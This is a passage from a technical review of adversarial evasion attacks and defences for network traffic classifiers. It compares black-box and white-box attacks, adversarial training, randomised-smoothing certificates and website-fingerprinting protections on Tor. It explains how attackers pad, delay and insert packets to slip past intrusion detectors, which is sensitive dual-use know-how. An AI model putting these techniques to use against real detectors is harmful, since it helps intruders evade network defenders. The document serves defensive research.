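They added this system to detectors that had already had adversarial training. In separating malicious from benign traffic, the average attack success rate fell from between 16% and 18% to about 6% for four attacks and to zero for the fifth. Most of the remaining successes took a single query because the detector had already mislabelled the unmodified flow, so much of the remaining 6% is ordinary detection error counted as evasion. Many of the mislabelled flows were infiltration traffic, which the detectors often missed.

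The system raised no false alarms on a stream of traffic simulated from the training set, but this was an easy test because the encoder had trained on the same data. A sensor that sends nearly identical reports all day might look much like an attacker, so the false-alarm rate on new traffic from such devices would be worth measuring.

The defence also examines each source address separately, whereas Amoeba's threat model gives the user many addresses. A result against a single-address attacker doesn't cover that case.

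NetMasquerade would be a harder test than the five attacks even if all its probes came from one address. If the system blocked NetMasquerade after 200 similar probes, the attack would already have reached about a third of its final success against NetBeacon. The system might also take longer to detect it, because the probes come from many different flows and may not be similar to one another. Liu and colleagues add that the volume of probing is small compared with normal traffic, since a single data-centre server handles about 500 flows per second.

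A defender can also make what the attacker has learned obsolete. Liu, Diallo and Patras expect that a censor could collect Amoeba's flows and retrain its classifier on them, which would force the user to learn a new policy. They didn't test what would happen if both sides kept retraining.

### Attackers who send no queries

Query detection gives no protection when the attacker doesn't query the target. The transfer attacks in the previous section need no queries if the attacker trains the surrogate on separate data. Neither does a newer attack on detectors for internet-connected devices, described in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026). The assumed attacker is an outsider who builds a network resembling the victim's, trains a surrogate on its traffic and attacks that surrogate. The target receives none of the attacker's traffic until the finished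 attack arrives, so there is no series of probes to detect. Debicha and colleagues call this black-box, although they define black-box attacks as relying solely on a model's inputs and outputs.

Flows crafted by querying one detector can also evade another that the attacker never queried. Zhang and colleagues took flows that had evaded one of their three networks and tried them on the other two. When the task was to label traffic as malicious or benign, between 22% and 70% of the flows also evaded the second network. When the task was to name the type of attack, between 30% and 90% did.

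Even random changes, which need no queries, left between 39% and 53% of malicious flows undetected on average in Liu and colleagues' tests. These figures include flows that the detectors would have missed anyway, so the share due to the changes is unknown.

Some defences don't rely on monitoring the attacker's queries. Zhang and colleagues combined their three networks and passed a flow only if all three labelled it benign. Before any adversarial training, this cut the five attacks' success on the malicious-or-benign task to between 8% and 14%. It should also help against transferred flows, since few of the adversarial flows evaded all three networks. Requiring agreement can cause more false alarms, but here precision fell only slightly, from about 96.8% for the single networks to 96.4%.

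Debicha and colleagues instead trained a detector to recognise adversarial traffic, and report that it caught most of the traffic their attack produced. Because it examines the altered flow, it can work even if the attacker sent no earlier probes. But they designed it for their own attack, so the result doesn't show how well it would work against an adaptive attack.

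## The same defended classifiers attacked with and without inside knowledge

Most of the comparisons so far varied other factors along with the attacker's knowledge, so knowledge is only one possible cause of any difference in attack success rates.

A better experiment keeps the classifier, the flows and the permitted changes fixed and varies only the attacker. The ordering argument then applies, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one must have missed evasions that the attacker had enough information to find. The design can also show when a defence's good score depends on the choice of attack.

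Jin and Apostolaki come closest to this design for traffic classifiers. Their 2025 USENIX Security paper introduces PANTS, a white-box tool that lets operators find weaknesses in their own classifiers and train against them. They compare it with two older attacks, Amoeba and BAP (blind adversarial perturbations). Amoeba, described in the previous section, is a black-box attack that learns from the classifier's decisions. BAP is a white-box attack that uses the classifier's gradients to train a generator of padding and delays.

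### Three tasks, four models and two attackers

| Task | Data | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| VPN detection | 8,577 flows | VPN or not |
| Application identification | 7,134 flows of mobile traffic | 18 applications |
| Video-call quality | 37,274 one-second samples | 11 resolutions |

Jin and Apostolaki trained four models for each task. A plain neural network and a random forest took statistics of the flow as input. A convolutional network (CNN) and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, took the size, direction and timing of up to 400 packets.

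The end-host attacker controls one end of the connection and can delay packets by up to 20%, pad up to 20% of them and insert up to 20 dummy packets. The in-path attacker controls a router and can delay packets. Each attacker can alter traffic in only one direction. Three tasks, four models and two attackers make 24 combinations.

### How PANTS keeps altered flows possible

PANTS starts with a standard attack on the model, using PGD for neural networks and ZOO for random forests. ZOO estimates gradients from changes in the model's output. The attack produces feature values that should fool the model but may not match any real flow.

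PANTS passes the features one at a time to an SMT solver, in order of how far the attack moved them, largest change first. An SMT solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or reports that none exist. Here the constraints describe how the classifier computes its features, what the network protocol allows, what the attacker can do and what the flow needs to stay usable. If no packet sequence has the requested value for a feature, PANTS drops that feature and tries the next. Finally, it runs the classifier on the sequences the solver found and keeps those the classifier mislabels.

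Suppose a flow has gaps of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds between packets, and the attacker may add at most 20% to its duration, or 12 milliseconds. PGD sets two targets, a longest gap of 45 milliseconds and a mean gap of 23. The solver rejects the target for the longest gap because it needs 15 milliseconds of added delay. The target for the mean needs only 9, so the solver returns a flow with that mean, and PANTS checks whether the classifier still misclassifies it.

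When the solver rejects a set of feature values, it proves only that no permitted flow has those values. This doesn't certify the classifier as robust, because a flow with other values might still evade it. PANTS also uses shortcuts on long flows, such as splitting them into chunks when the solver runs out of time. Its success rate is therefore a lower bound on a classifier's vulnerability, whereas Zaro's exact search on tree models could rule out every permitted change.

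### White-box access doesn't make an attack strong

Before any defence, the median success rate was 35.31% for PANTS, 19.57% for Amoeba and 10.31% for BAP. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation was 0.77 points for PANTS, 3.12 for Amoeba and 2.61 for BAP. The gap between PANTS and Amoeba is about five times Amoeba's standard deviation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

An operator who relied on BAP for a white-box test would have seen about half the evasion that a black-box attack could find. Jin and Apostolaki ran BAP without the limits that apply to a whole flow, which it can't enforce, so tighter limits don't explain the gap. However, BAP's median covers only 12 of the 24 combinations, because BAP needs gradients all the way back to the packets and so ran only on the transformers and CNNs.

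BAP, PANTS and Amoeba also differ in how much information they have about the traffic, not only about the classifier. BAP has less than the other two, and *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) explains that its perturbations don't depend on the flow being altered. PANTS works on a complete recorded flow, so it can choose an early delay to suit a much later packet. Amoeba goes through the flow packet by packet.

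An attack can succeed far more often when it knows the later packets in advance. Wu and colleagues developed an attack, also called NetGuise, that pads and delays the first 30 packets of a connection to make one application resemble another. With all 30 packets visible in advance, it succeeded 82.0% of the time on VPN traffic and 81.8% on mobile traffic. When it had to commit to each change before seeing the next packet, its average success rate fell to 33.2% on VPN traffic and 5.6% on mobile traffic. Knowing the later packets may also explain some of PANTS's lead over Amoeba.

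Success rates also vary widely between cases, which the medians don't show. On application identification, PANTS as an end-host attacker evaded the plain network 81.12% of the time, the CNN 94.25% and the transformer 99.80%. In the NetMasquerade tests, Liu and colleagues found that Amoeba's success rate ranged from about 25% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector and the traffic.

### Training on one attack and testing with another

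Jin and Apostolaki then used the attacks to train defences. They generated altered flows against a trained classifier, added them to its training data with the correct labels, trained it further and repeated the process. They made one set of defended classifiers with flows from PANTS and another with flows from Amoeba, and attacked both sets with all three methods.

The table gives the improvement in robustness over the undefended classifiers. The figures must be relative falls in attack success, because BAP's median success was only about 10% without a defence. A fall from 20% to 10% would count as a 50% improvement.

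| Test attack | Trained on PANTS flows | Trained on Amoeba flows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANTS (white-box) | 57.65% | 20.89% | 2.8 |
| Amoeba (black-box) | 49.98% | 36.89% | 1.4 |
| BAP (white-box) | 50.52% | 7.50% | 6.7 |

Training on PANTS flows gave better protection against all three attacks, including Amoeba itself, but the size of the advantage depended on the attack. It was 176%, 35% and 574% in the three tests taken separately. Jin and Apostolaki report that PANTS training is 142% more effective, a figure they get by averaging each column before comparing the averages.

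Testing a defence only with the attack it was trained on can greatly overstate its general robustness. The robustness of Amoeba-trained classifiers improved by 36.89% against Amoeba, about five times the improvement against BAP. PANTS training also did best against its own attack, but by a margin of only 7 to 8 points.

BAP is the most neutral of the three tests because neither defence trained on its flows. But it is the weakest attack and was run on only half the models, so the ratio of 6.7 may not hold more widely. The gap between the two defences is narrowest under the only black-box test, but one of them had trained on that attack. A second black-box attack, new to both defences, would show whether the gap is narrow because of the attacker's limited knowledge or because of that training.

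The problem also affects newer work. Alatawi found that adversarial training cut the average success of eight transfer attacks from 56% to 25%, though the gains varied by attack. An ensemble of adversarially trained models cut it from 41% to 3%. A second stage of that system identifies which attack altered a flow, so the system must have been trained on examples of those attacks. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

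Jin and Apostolaki suspect that Amoeba's flows make poorer training data because the attack repeatedly exploits one weakness instead of searching for others. The number of flows may also matter. PANTS produced between 1.16 and 180 flows per original, while Amoeba produced too few successful flows to train on in the in-path version of the video-call task. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gain from PANTS. Adding synthetic ordinary traffic from the NetShare generator was at least 92% less effective for three of the model types and gave the plain network no protection.

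### Attackers who adapt or have more power

Jin and Apostolaki retrained Amoeba against each defended classifier, which made it an adaptive attack. PANTS and the retrained Amoeba still found some evasions, though fewer than before the defence.

Jin and Apostolaki also attacked two of the PANTS-trained application classifiers, the plain network and the CNN, with 18 attackers of differing powers, nine white-box and nine black-box. Three of the limits on how attackers could change traffic appeared in both groups. The defended plain network was 72% more robust than the original against an attacker who could split packets and could delay, pad and insert twice as much as the attacker used in training. The defence therefore did not depend on the exact limits used in training. They suggest that training had led the models to rely less on accidental patterns in the data and more on meaningful ones.

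### When another model's attack works better

Jin and Apostolaki also tested whether flows that PANTS computed against one undefended model would fool the others. The table gives success rates for the end-host attacker on application identification. Where the row and column match, PANTS attacked the model directly.

| Flows computed against | Plain network | Random forest | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
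| Plain network | 81.12% | 74.20% | 32.86% | 36.34% |
| Random forest | 95.54% | 66.50% | 41.80% | 36.52% |
| Transformer | 91.96% | 67.05% | 99.80% | 87.76% |
| CNN | 93.08% | 70.44% | 100.00% | 94.25% |

The direct attack had the highest success rate only against the CNN. Against the plain network, flows computed on any other model succeeded more often, by 11 to 14 percentage points. Each cell uses only the flows that both models originally labelled correctly, so the samples differ slightly down each column. That could explain the half-point gap between two of the forest results, but probably not a gap of 14 points.

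So although PANTS is a much better white-box attack than BAP, it can also underestimate a model's vulnerability. An operator could test each classifier on all four sets of flows and count a flow as a successful evasion if any version of it evades the classifier, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for combining attacks.

The choice of surrogate also matters. Flows computed against the CNN or the transformer fooled the other models at least 67% of the time, while those computed against the plain network or the forest fooled the CNN and the transformer at most 42% of the time. With a good surrogate, an attacker could do almost as well without the target's weights. But all four models had the same training data, which a real outsider might not have.

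### PANTS without inside knowledge

All these results come from Jin and Apostolaki, who developed PANTS and also had to adapt the competing attacks. They limited Amoeba to one direction of traffic, let it insert packets and changed its reward for tasks with more than two labels. They also built the limits on changes into Amoeba, which made it more successful than when they discarded the flows that broke those limits. Amoeba's developers might have tuned it differently. The software package for outside reviewers runs PANTS on part of the data and leaves out the baseline tests, so reviewers can't use it to confirm the comparison. Jin and Apostolaki don't claim that the defended classifiers can resist every attack.

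Wu and colleagues provide some independent evidence. They attacked four classifiers that label traffic from the first 30 packets, and let every method pad and delay packets but not insert them. They removed PANTS's inside knowledge by computing its flows on a surrogate, and also trained BAP on a surrogate. The table gives the average rate at which the classifiers labelled altered traffic as a chosen application.

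| Attack | Video streaming | Mobile apps | VPN traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 28.6% | 22.2% | 18.5% |
| Amoeba | 73.7% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| PANTS on a surrogate | 66.8% | 58.2% | 61.6% |

BAP again came last, but PANTS no longer beat Amoeba. This suggests much of PANTS's original lead came from knowing the target, though the change in permitted operations could also have contributed. Amoeba's lead was small, and only 0.1 points on VPN traffic. Wu and colleagues also tested their own competing attack, which came first on every dataset.

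They then let both sides adapt on the VPN traffic. In each round, the attacker retrained against the latest classifier, and the defender trained a new classifier on the original data plus that round's altered flows. After one round, Amoeba's success rate fell from about 60% to 31.6% and PANTS's to 28.7%. After four rounds, both were near 17%, while NetGuise still succeeded 43.5% of the time.

In this contest, each classifier faced a retrained version of the attack whose flows it had been trained on. The 17% figure therefore doesn't measure how well a classifier trained on PANTS flows would resist NetGuise. The defender also kept only the latest round's altered flows, so an older version of the same attack might work again.

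### Do the training flows have to be realistic?

PANTS produces about 1.7 training flows per second. PGD is much faster, but it doesn't enforce the rules of network traffic, and Jin and Apostolaki blame the resulting impossible flows for the accuracy that neural classifiers lose in ordinary adversarial training. PANTS training preserved accuracy, but it also adds altered flows to the originals, whereas ordinary adversarial training replaces the originals. That replacement may explain part of the lost accuracy.

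Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about PGD. They trained neural networks to detect traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and attacked them with FENCE, a realistic attack that follows gradients but adjusts related features together so that they stay consistent. All of FENCE's altered flows satisfied the dataset's known constraints, while none of PGD's did. The table gives the share of botnet flows that the networks still detected under FENCE.

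| Botnet | No adversarial training | Trained with PGD | Trained with FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |

Training on PGD's unrealistic flows was as effective as training on FENCE's realistic ones and did less harm to ordinary performance. On Virut, the detector's AUC (50 for guessing, 100 for perfect separation) fell from 79.96 to 78.75 after PGD training and to 71.91 after FENCE training. This version of PGD stopped as soon as it fooled the model, which avoids unnecessarily large changes.

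Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the success to the similarity of the two attacks. Both attacks moved flows in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, and made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. But FENCE, like PGD, is a gradient attack in feature space, so the test covers only an attack similar to the one used in training. Simonetto and colleagues later found botnet detectors that withstood every gradient attack but failed against a gradient-free search.

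The perfect scores are also calculated only on botnet flows, so they need to be read alongside a false-positive rate. AUC isn't a substitute because it measures how well a detector ranks flows, not where its alarm threshold is set.

The same study found no such benefit for detecting Windows malware. The realistic attack in that case, AIMED, modifies a program file and runs the result to check that it still works. The detector caught 76.25% of AIMED's files without adversarial training, 76.83% after training with PGD and 95.24% after training with AIMED. Training with four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference. PGD and AIMED moved inputs in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.39, and AIMED made far larger changes. For text classifiers, training with unrealistic examples gave partial protection.

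*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) found that training a malware detector against one attack did not reliably protect it against another. The study tested a detector that regularly adapts to new malware, using white-box PGD on the detector's inputs and MalGuise, a black-box attack that edits working programs and sees the detector's score. Against the undefended detector, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise 13% of the time. Training on PGD examples cut PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2% but gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Training on MalGuise examples cut MalGuise's success rate to about 5% or less, but PGD still succeeded every time.

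That experiment can't separate the effect of what an attacker knows from the effect of what it can change, because its two attackers differ in both. It also suggests that a defence may be much weaker against attackers stronger than those it was trained against. One defence kept PGD's success rate to 9% when trained with the budget used in the test, but the rate was 70% when it was trained with a quarter of that budget. The PANTS-trained network was more robust when the attack's limits were doubled, but that test used a different kind of attack and a different kind of data.

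Li and colleagues used a method that would also suit traffic classifiers. They set every detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate and attacked only the malware that all nine detectors had originally caught, so each defence faced the same files. But these files are the easiest to detect, and there can be very few of them. One month's test had only 54 at the strictest threshold.

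## Certificates that hold whatever the attacker knows

Every robustness score so far, except those from Zaro's exact search on tree models, could fall if someone found a better attack. A certificate, by contrast, proves that no change within a stated region alters the classifier's decision. This proof holds whether the attacker has the weights, sends queries or knows nothing, so the only part of the threat model that still matters is which changes the region covers. Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for almost any classifier, including neural networks far too large to search exactly.

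### From noisy copies to a proof

Smoothing replaces a model's single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses the standard procedure on each flow's features:

1. Make 20 copies, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and find the most common label.
2. Make 200 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
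3. From the count, calculate p, a lower limit on the label's true share of the vote, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and a certified L2 radius R. Otherwise abstain.

The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the model labels 180 of the 200 copies malicious. Then p is about 0.82 and R is about 0.23. Even if all 200 copies agree, p is only 0.966, so the largest possible radius with these settings is 0.456.

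The proof compares noisy copies of the original flow with noisy copies of the altered flow. If the attacker moves the flow a distance d, the two clouds of copies still overlap. The label loses the most votes when the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the move, and even then it keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.1 leaves "malicious" with at least 70% of the vote, and its guaranteed share falls to half at a move of 0.23.

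This calculation doesn't involve gradients or queries. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the noise level and the radius. But the noise drawn for a particular flow must stay secret, because an attacker who knew it could target that flow's 200 noisy copies instead of the vote as a whole. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original model used without noise.

Results usually appear as certified accuracy, the share of test flows that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Wrong labels and abstentions count as failures.

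### A separate limit for each feature

Ordinary smoothing treats a change of 0.1 as equally large in every feature, which suits pixels better than traffic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, therefore fit the amount of noise to each feature. In the simpler version of their method, feature i has a noise scale wᵢ, and the certified region contains every change δ that satisfies

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{w_i}\right)^2 \le r^2$$

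If two features have scales of 0.5 and 0.1 and r = 1, the first can change by 0.5 or the second by 0.1, but not both at once. BARS learns the scales by moving noisy copies towards the decision boundary, then adjusts the overall noise level to maximise the average radius.

Wang and colleagues tested BARS on Kitsune, on CADE (which detects unfamiliar classes of traffic) and on ACID (which sorts malicious traffic into types). They averaged the limits over all features and flows, counting wrong predictions as zero. Across ten groups of traffic, BARS's average was 1.3 to 4.2 times that of ordinary smoothing. For ACID, it rose from 0.34 to 0.51 on botnet traffic and from 0.11 to 0.15 on attempts to guess file-server passwords. BARS certified 1,000 Kitsune inputs in about 20 seconds, while methods that analyse the network exhaustively took two to four hours.

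Each limit assumes that the other features stay fixed, so an average of 0.15 doesn't mean that every feature can change by 0.15 at once. For Kitsune, Wang and colleagues certified only inputs that it classified as normal, reasoning that anomalous ones lie far from the boundary. Those certificates show that a small change won't turn normal traffic into a false alarm, but they don't cover evasion, in which an attacker alters malicious traffic to avoid detection.

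### An attack from outside the region

Liu and colleagues added BARS to two detectors, Whisper and a recurrent network, and attacked them with NetMasquerade, their hard-label attack, which learns from whether its probes are blocked or passed. The attack's success rate stayed high on all eight datasets, and on some it was higher than without BARS, probably because the added noise made the detectors less accurate.

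This doesn't refute the proof behind BARS, because BARS certifies limited changes to features, while NetMasquerade changes packets and can insert new ones. Suppose one feature is the shortest gap between packets divided by 20 milliseconds, and a flow whose shortest gap is 10 milliseconds has a certified radius of 0.23. Inserting a dummy packet 1 millisecond after another cuts the shortest gap to 1 millisecond. This changes the feature by 9/20, or 0.45, about twice the radius.

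Liu and colleagues give this as the main reason for the attack's success. Measuring how far each evading flow lies from its original in feature space would test this explanation. An evading flow inside the certified region would point to a mistake in the implementation, apart from the rare errors that sampling allows. The recurrent network is a doubtful test of BARS in any case, because Wang and colleagues say it can't be used for systems that analyse sequences.

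### Converting a radius into a budget

Li's July 2026 study certifies detectors built on large language models, which receive a flow's features as text. It is a companion to the study of attacks on such classifiers described earlier. The noise affects only the features that Li considers the attacker can directly control, such as the port, the TCP flags and the number and size of packets sent. The certificate assumes that all other features stay fixed, including the server's replies and some timing statistics for the whole flow.

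The attacks in the companion study have an L-infinity budget of at least 0.05, but the certificates use L2 distance. If all 14 modifiable features in one dataset change by 0.05, the L2 length is 0.05 × √14, or 0.19. With 27 features, it is 0.26. Li reports most results at L2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15, which are both too small to cover that budget. A radius of 0.05 covers L-infinity changes only up to about 0.01.

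These two radii are reporting thresholds, and many flows are certified at larger radii. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.25, first for LLaMA3-8B and then for Qwen3-8B.

| Dataset | Modifiable features | L2 length of the full 0.05 change | Certified at radius 0.05 | Certified at the full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.19 | 76%, 68% | 69%, 55% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.25 | 82%, 100% | 65%, 100% |
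| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.26 | 76%, 69% | 66%, 65% |

More than half the flows in these samples of 120 to 168 have a certificate that covers the 0.05 budget. The models had to train on noisy copies first, and the RT-IoT2022 results took twice as many copies as the others. With the usual number of copies, only 3% to 4% of the RT-IoT2022 flows had a large enough certificate.

The next budget in the companion study is 0.15. Certifying a flow at that budget requires a radius of at least 0.56, but the maximum radius at this noise level is 0.456, so no flow can be certified. More noise raises the maximum but usually lowers accuracy.

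The restriction to directly controllable features is a bigger problem. In CIC-IDS-2018, the number of packets sent is modifiable but the average gap between packets in the flow is not. A dummy packet usually changes both, and any change to the average gap, however small, takes the flow outside the certificate. Changing a TCP flag from 0 to 1 also moves the flow by more than twice the maximum radius.

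Adding noise to every feature avoids the first difficulty and need not reduce accuracy much. When Li trained models for this kind of smoothing, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was about as high as with the restricted version, or higher, in two of four cases. On HIKARI-2021 it was 99% for both models, compared with 82% and 100% for the restricted version. On CIC-IDS-2018 it was 57% and 64%, compared with 76% and 68%.

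Smoothing also takes time. Each certificate needs at least 200 runs of a language model, which Li says rules out real-time use.

### Certified accuracy and attack success measure different things

Li also attacked the smoothed detectors with examples computed on an XGBoost surrogate. At ε = 0.05 on CIC-IDS-2018, the attack fooled Qwen3-8B on 8.6% of flows, so 91.4% survived. Certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was 67.5%. Li warns that the survival rate and certified accuracy aren't directly comparable, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how much the certificate underestimates robustness.

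The 91.4% includes only flows that the detector labelled correctly before the attack, while the 67.5% is a share of all flows. The smoothed detector labelled 79% of all flows correctly before the attack, so about 72% (0.79 × 91.4%) were still labelled correctly after it. The comparable certified figure is 55%, measured at the radius that covers the attack's full budget.

For this budget and these features, the detector's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 55%, the lower limit set by the certificate, and about 72%, the upper limit set by the attack. The upper figure is approximate because Li used 20 noisy copies per flow in the attack test but 200 for certification.

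A larger certified radius doesn't predict an attack's success rate either. Wang and colleagues retrained ACID with BARS noise, and the certified radii of many password-guessing flows grew. They then attacked the retrained classifier with changes of up to 0.2 in each feature. PGD's success rate fell from 100% to 40%, but BAP's fell only to 85%. The attacks could change every feature by up to 0.2 at once, which allows changes far outside a certified region whose average limit for one feature is about 0.15.

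### Does certification imply security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security. A certificate gives a distance within which the label can't change, but it doesn't show that the label is right. Their example is a classifier that always returns the same label with 75% of the vote. This classifier would certify every input, however inaccurate it was. An intrusion detector that labelled everything benign could likewise certify every malicious flow as benign.

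This objection is easy to meet in a laboratory test, because the tester knows the true labels and certified accuracy counts wrong predictions as failures. An operator sees only the flow that arrives, which the attacker may already have altered. If the detector labels that flow benign with a certified radius of 0.4, it would not label any flow within 0.4 of it malicious. But the original malicious flow could lie further away, or the detector could have labelled it benign too.

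Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that altered inputs may tend to have small radii, because they often lie near a decision boundary, but call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. Wang and colleagues used the same tendency to detect evasion, flagging flows that ACID labelled benign if their BARS radius was below 0.15. This caught all the botnet flows altered by BAP, and about 95% of the flagged flows were real evasions. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the check and aimed for a larger radius. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can guide an attacker by revealing where adversarial inputs can't be, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

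Their other main objection is that most certificates use distances such as L2, which leave out many real attacks. Jin and Apostolaki prefer empirical tests with PANTS for a similar reason, since adding one dummy packet can move traffic outside the range that a feature-space guarantee covers.

### Certificates over packet changes

A certificate doesn't have to be stated in feature space. Liu and colleagues suggest certifying traffic against a limited number of inserted packets, and random deletion shows how a proof of that kind can work. Suppose the defender makes copies of a flow, deletes each packet with a probability of 90%, calculates the features from the remaining packets and takes a vote. If the attacker inserts one packet without changing the others, the new packet disappears from 90% of the copies. Those copies follow the same distribution as copies of the original flow. A label with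 a share p of the original vote therefore keeps at least 0.9p, and after k insertions it keeps at least

$$0.9^k\,p$$

If p is 0.966, the label keeps a majority of at least 51% after the attacker inserts six packets, wherever they go and however large they are. The proof no longer holds after seven. The drawback is that the classifier must work from about a tenth of each flow.

*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by certifying classifiers against combinations of padding, delays and discrete changes such as dummy packets. Its smoothing method includes these kinds of change in the noisy copies, so it covers the operation that defeated BARS, up to a certified limit. It also works with classifiers that use flow statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes.

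Yan and colleagues tested CertTA on six classifiers and two datasets, using the attacks Amoeba, BAP (under the name Blanket) and Prism. They report that CertTA gave much stronger guarantees than ordinary smoothing, BARS or RS-Del, with very little loss of performance on unaltered traffic. They did not test NetMasquerade against CertTA. Doing so would show how many of NetMasquerade's changes stay within the certified limits.

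An attacker can still exceed those limits, so Yan and colleagues combine CertTA with an anomaly detector. Small changes should fall within the certificate, and large ones should make the flow look unusual. They report consistently high defence rates against weak and strong versions of the three attacks. But the certificate covers only the small changes, and the evidence that the detector catches large ones is empirical. One of their detectors is Kitsune, which NetMasquerade usually evaded in Liu and colleagues' tests.

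## When the classifier is the eavesdropper and the altered traffic is the defence

The certificates in the previous section help whoever runs the classifier. If that is an eavesdropper, a classifier that stays accurate on altered traffic is a threat to the people whose traffic it classifies.

The best-studied case is website fingerprinting. Tor, an anonymity network, encrypts a user's traffic in layers and sends it through three relays, so that no single relay has both the user's address and the website's. An eavesdropper between the user and the first relay, such as an internet provider, can't read the packets or see their destination, but can see the pattern of incoming and outgoing packets, which differs between websites. The eavesdropper can visit a list of websites through Tor, record the traffic and train a classifier on it. When users visit only sites on that list, the best classifiers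 identify the right one more than 98% of the time. Device identification works in a similar way, using packet sizes and timing to tell a camera from a smart speaker.

Users can protect themselves by adding dummy packets or delays, often with help from a relay that alters the traffic coming back. Papers on the subject call the eavesdropper the attacker and the altered traffic the defence, but this report calls them the observer and the protection.

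### How the reversal changes a result

| | Intrusion detection | Website fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the classifier | The network's defender | The observer |
| Who alters the traffic | The intruder | The user |
| "White-box" | The intruder knows the detector | The user's software knows the observer's model |
| Adversarial training | A defence | A way to defeat the protection |
| 90% accuracy on altered traffic | A robust detector | A failed protection |

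A white-box test is lenient on a method that protects traffic, although it is harsh on one that defends a classifier. By the ordering argument, an ideal white-box method lowers the classifier's accuracy at least as far as a black-box one, and here low accuracy is the aim. A cautious test of a traffic protection therefore assumes that the user knows little about the observer's model. *Mockingbird* (Rahman, Imani and colleagues, 2019) calls its own white-box setting overly optimistic and uses it only to tune parameters. Even in that setting, the user knows only the architecture of the observer's network, because the observer trains its own weights.

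Scores also need converting to a common measure before they can be compared. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, report "protection success", the share of visits that the observer mislabels. Mathews, Holland and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: A Critical Evaluation of Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, report the observer's accuracy. For Mockingbird, the defence by Rahman and colleagues, the first paper gives a worst case of 69% on one dataset and the second lists 62%, so the observer is right 31% of the time in the first and 62% in the second. The 62% comes from an earlier study of observers that use packet timing, which may explain part of the gap.

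Protection success also has to be judged against the number of possible labels. With 900 websites, a protection success of 97% leaves the observer right 3% of the time, 27 times the rate of random guessing. An observer whose first guess is wrong may also have narrowed the options. Walkie-Talkie, a defence that makes pairs of websites look alike, held one classifier to 49.7% accuracy, but the true site was among the classifier's top two guesses 98.4% of the time.

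### Observers who retrain

*A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many early defences based on adversarial examples needed the complete recording of a visit, needed to know the observer's model, or failed once the observer retrained.

Not knowing the eavesdropper's model was a fairly small obstacle. Rahman and colleagues first used the Carlini–Wagner attack to compute traffic changes on a simple neural network. The altered traffic reduced the accuracy of a different, stronger network from 98% to 3%, and the accuracy of a classifier with hand-designed features from 92% to 31%. After the stronger network was trained on altered traffic, its accuracy reached 97%.

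A toy case shows how a protection can fail so completely. Suppose site A always opens with a burst of 10 packets and site B with a burst of 20, and the observer's threshold is 15. A protection that adds 10 dummy packets to every opening burst raises A's burst to 20 and B's to 30. The observer labels everything B and is right half the time. After retraining, it moves the threshold to 25 and is right every time. If the protection instead pads only A's burst, to 20, it uses fewer dummy packets and both sites look the same on this feature, so no threshold does better than guessing.

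The general point resembles the ordering argument. Let Acc(f, T) be the accuracy of classifier f on traffic altered by protection T, and let f₀ be the classifier trained before the protection existed. An observer who can choose from a set F that includes f₀ can reach

$$\max_{f \in F}\,\mathrm{Acc}(f, T) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Acc}(f_0, T)$$

A test against f₀ alone gives only a lower limit on the observer's accuracy, so it may make the defence look stronger than it is. Mathews and colleagues argue that the observer "always acts last", and they train their classifiers on the latest version of each defence.

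| Protection | Observer's accuracy, trained on ordinary traffic | Observer's accuracy, trained on protected traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner changes | 3% | 97% |
| Blind perturbations | 16% | 89.6% |
| Mockingbird | – | 42% to 58% |
| Dolos | About 2% | Up to about 6%, or 13% after training on many secrets |

Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, designed blind perturbations (called BAP in earlier sections) to work on live connections. They found that existing defences for classifiers did poorly against them, so they designed a tailored countermeasure. Mathews and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on the perturbed traffic. The 16% in the table is the original result and the 89.6% is from Mathews and colleagues, who used different data, so the difference doesn't exactly measure what retraining gained. But accuracy on their data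 was 95.1% without any protection, so the perturbations gave little protection after retraining. They add that the software generating the perturbations would have to be public to work at scale, which would let any observer use it to produce training data.

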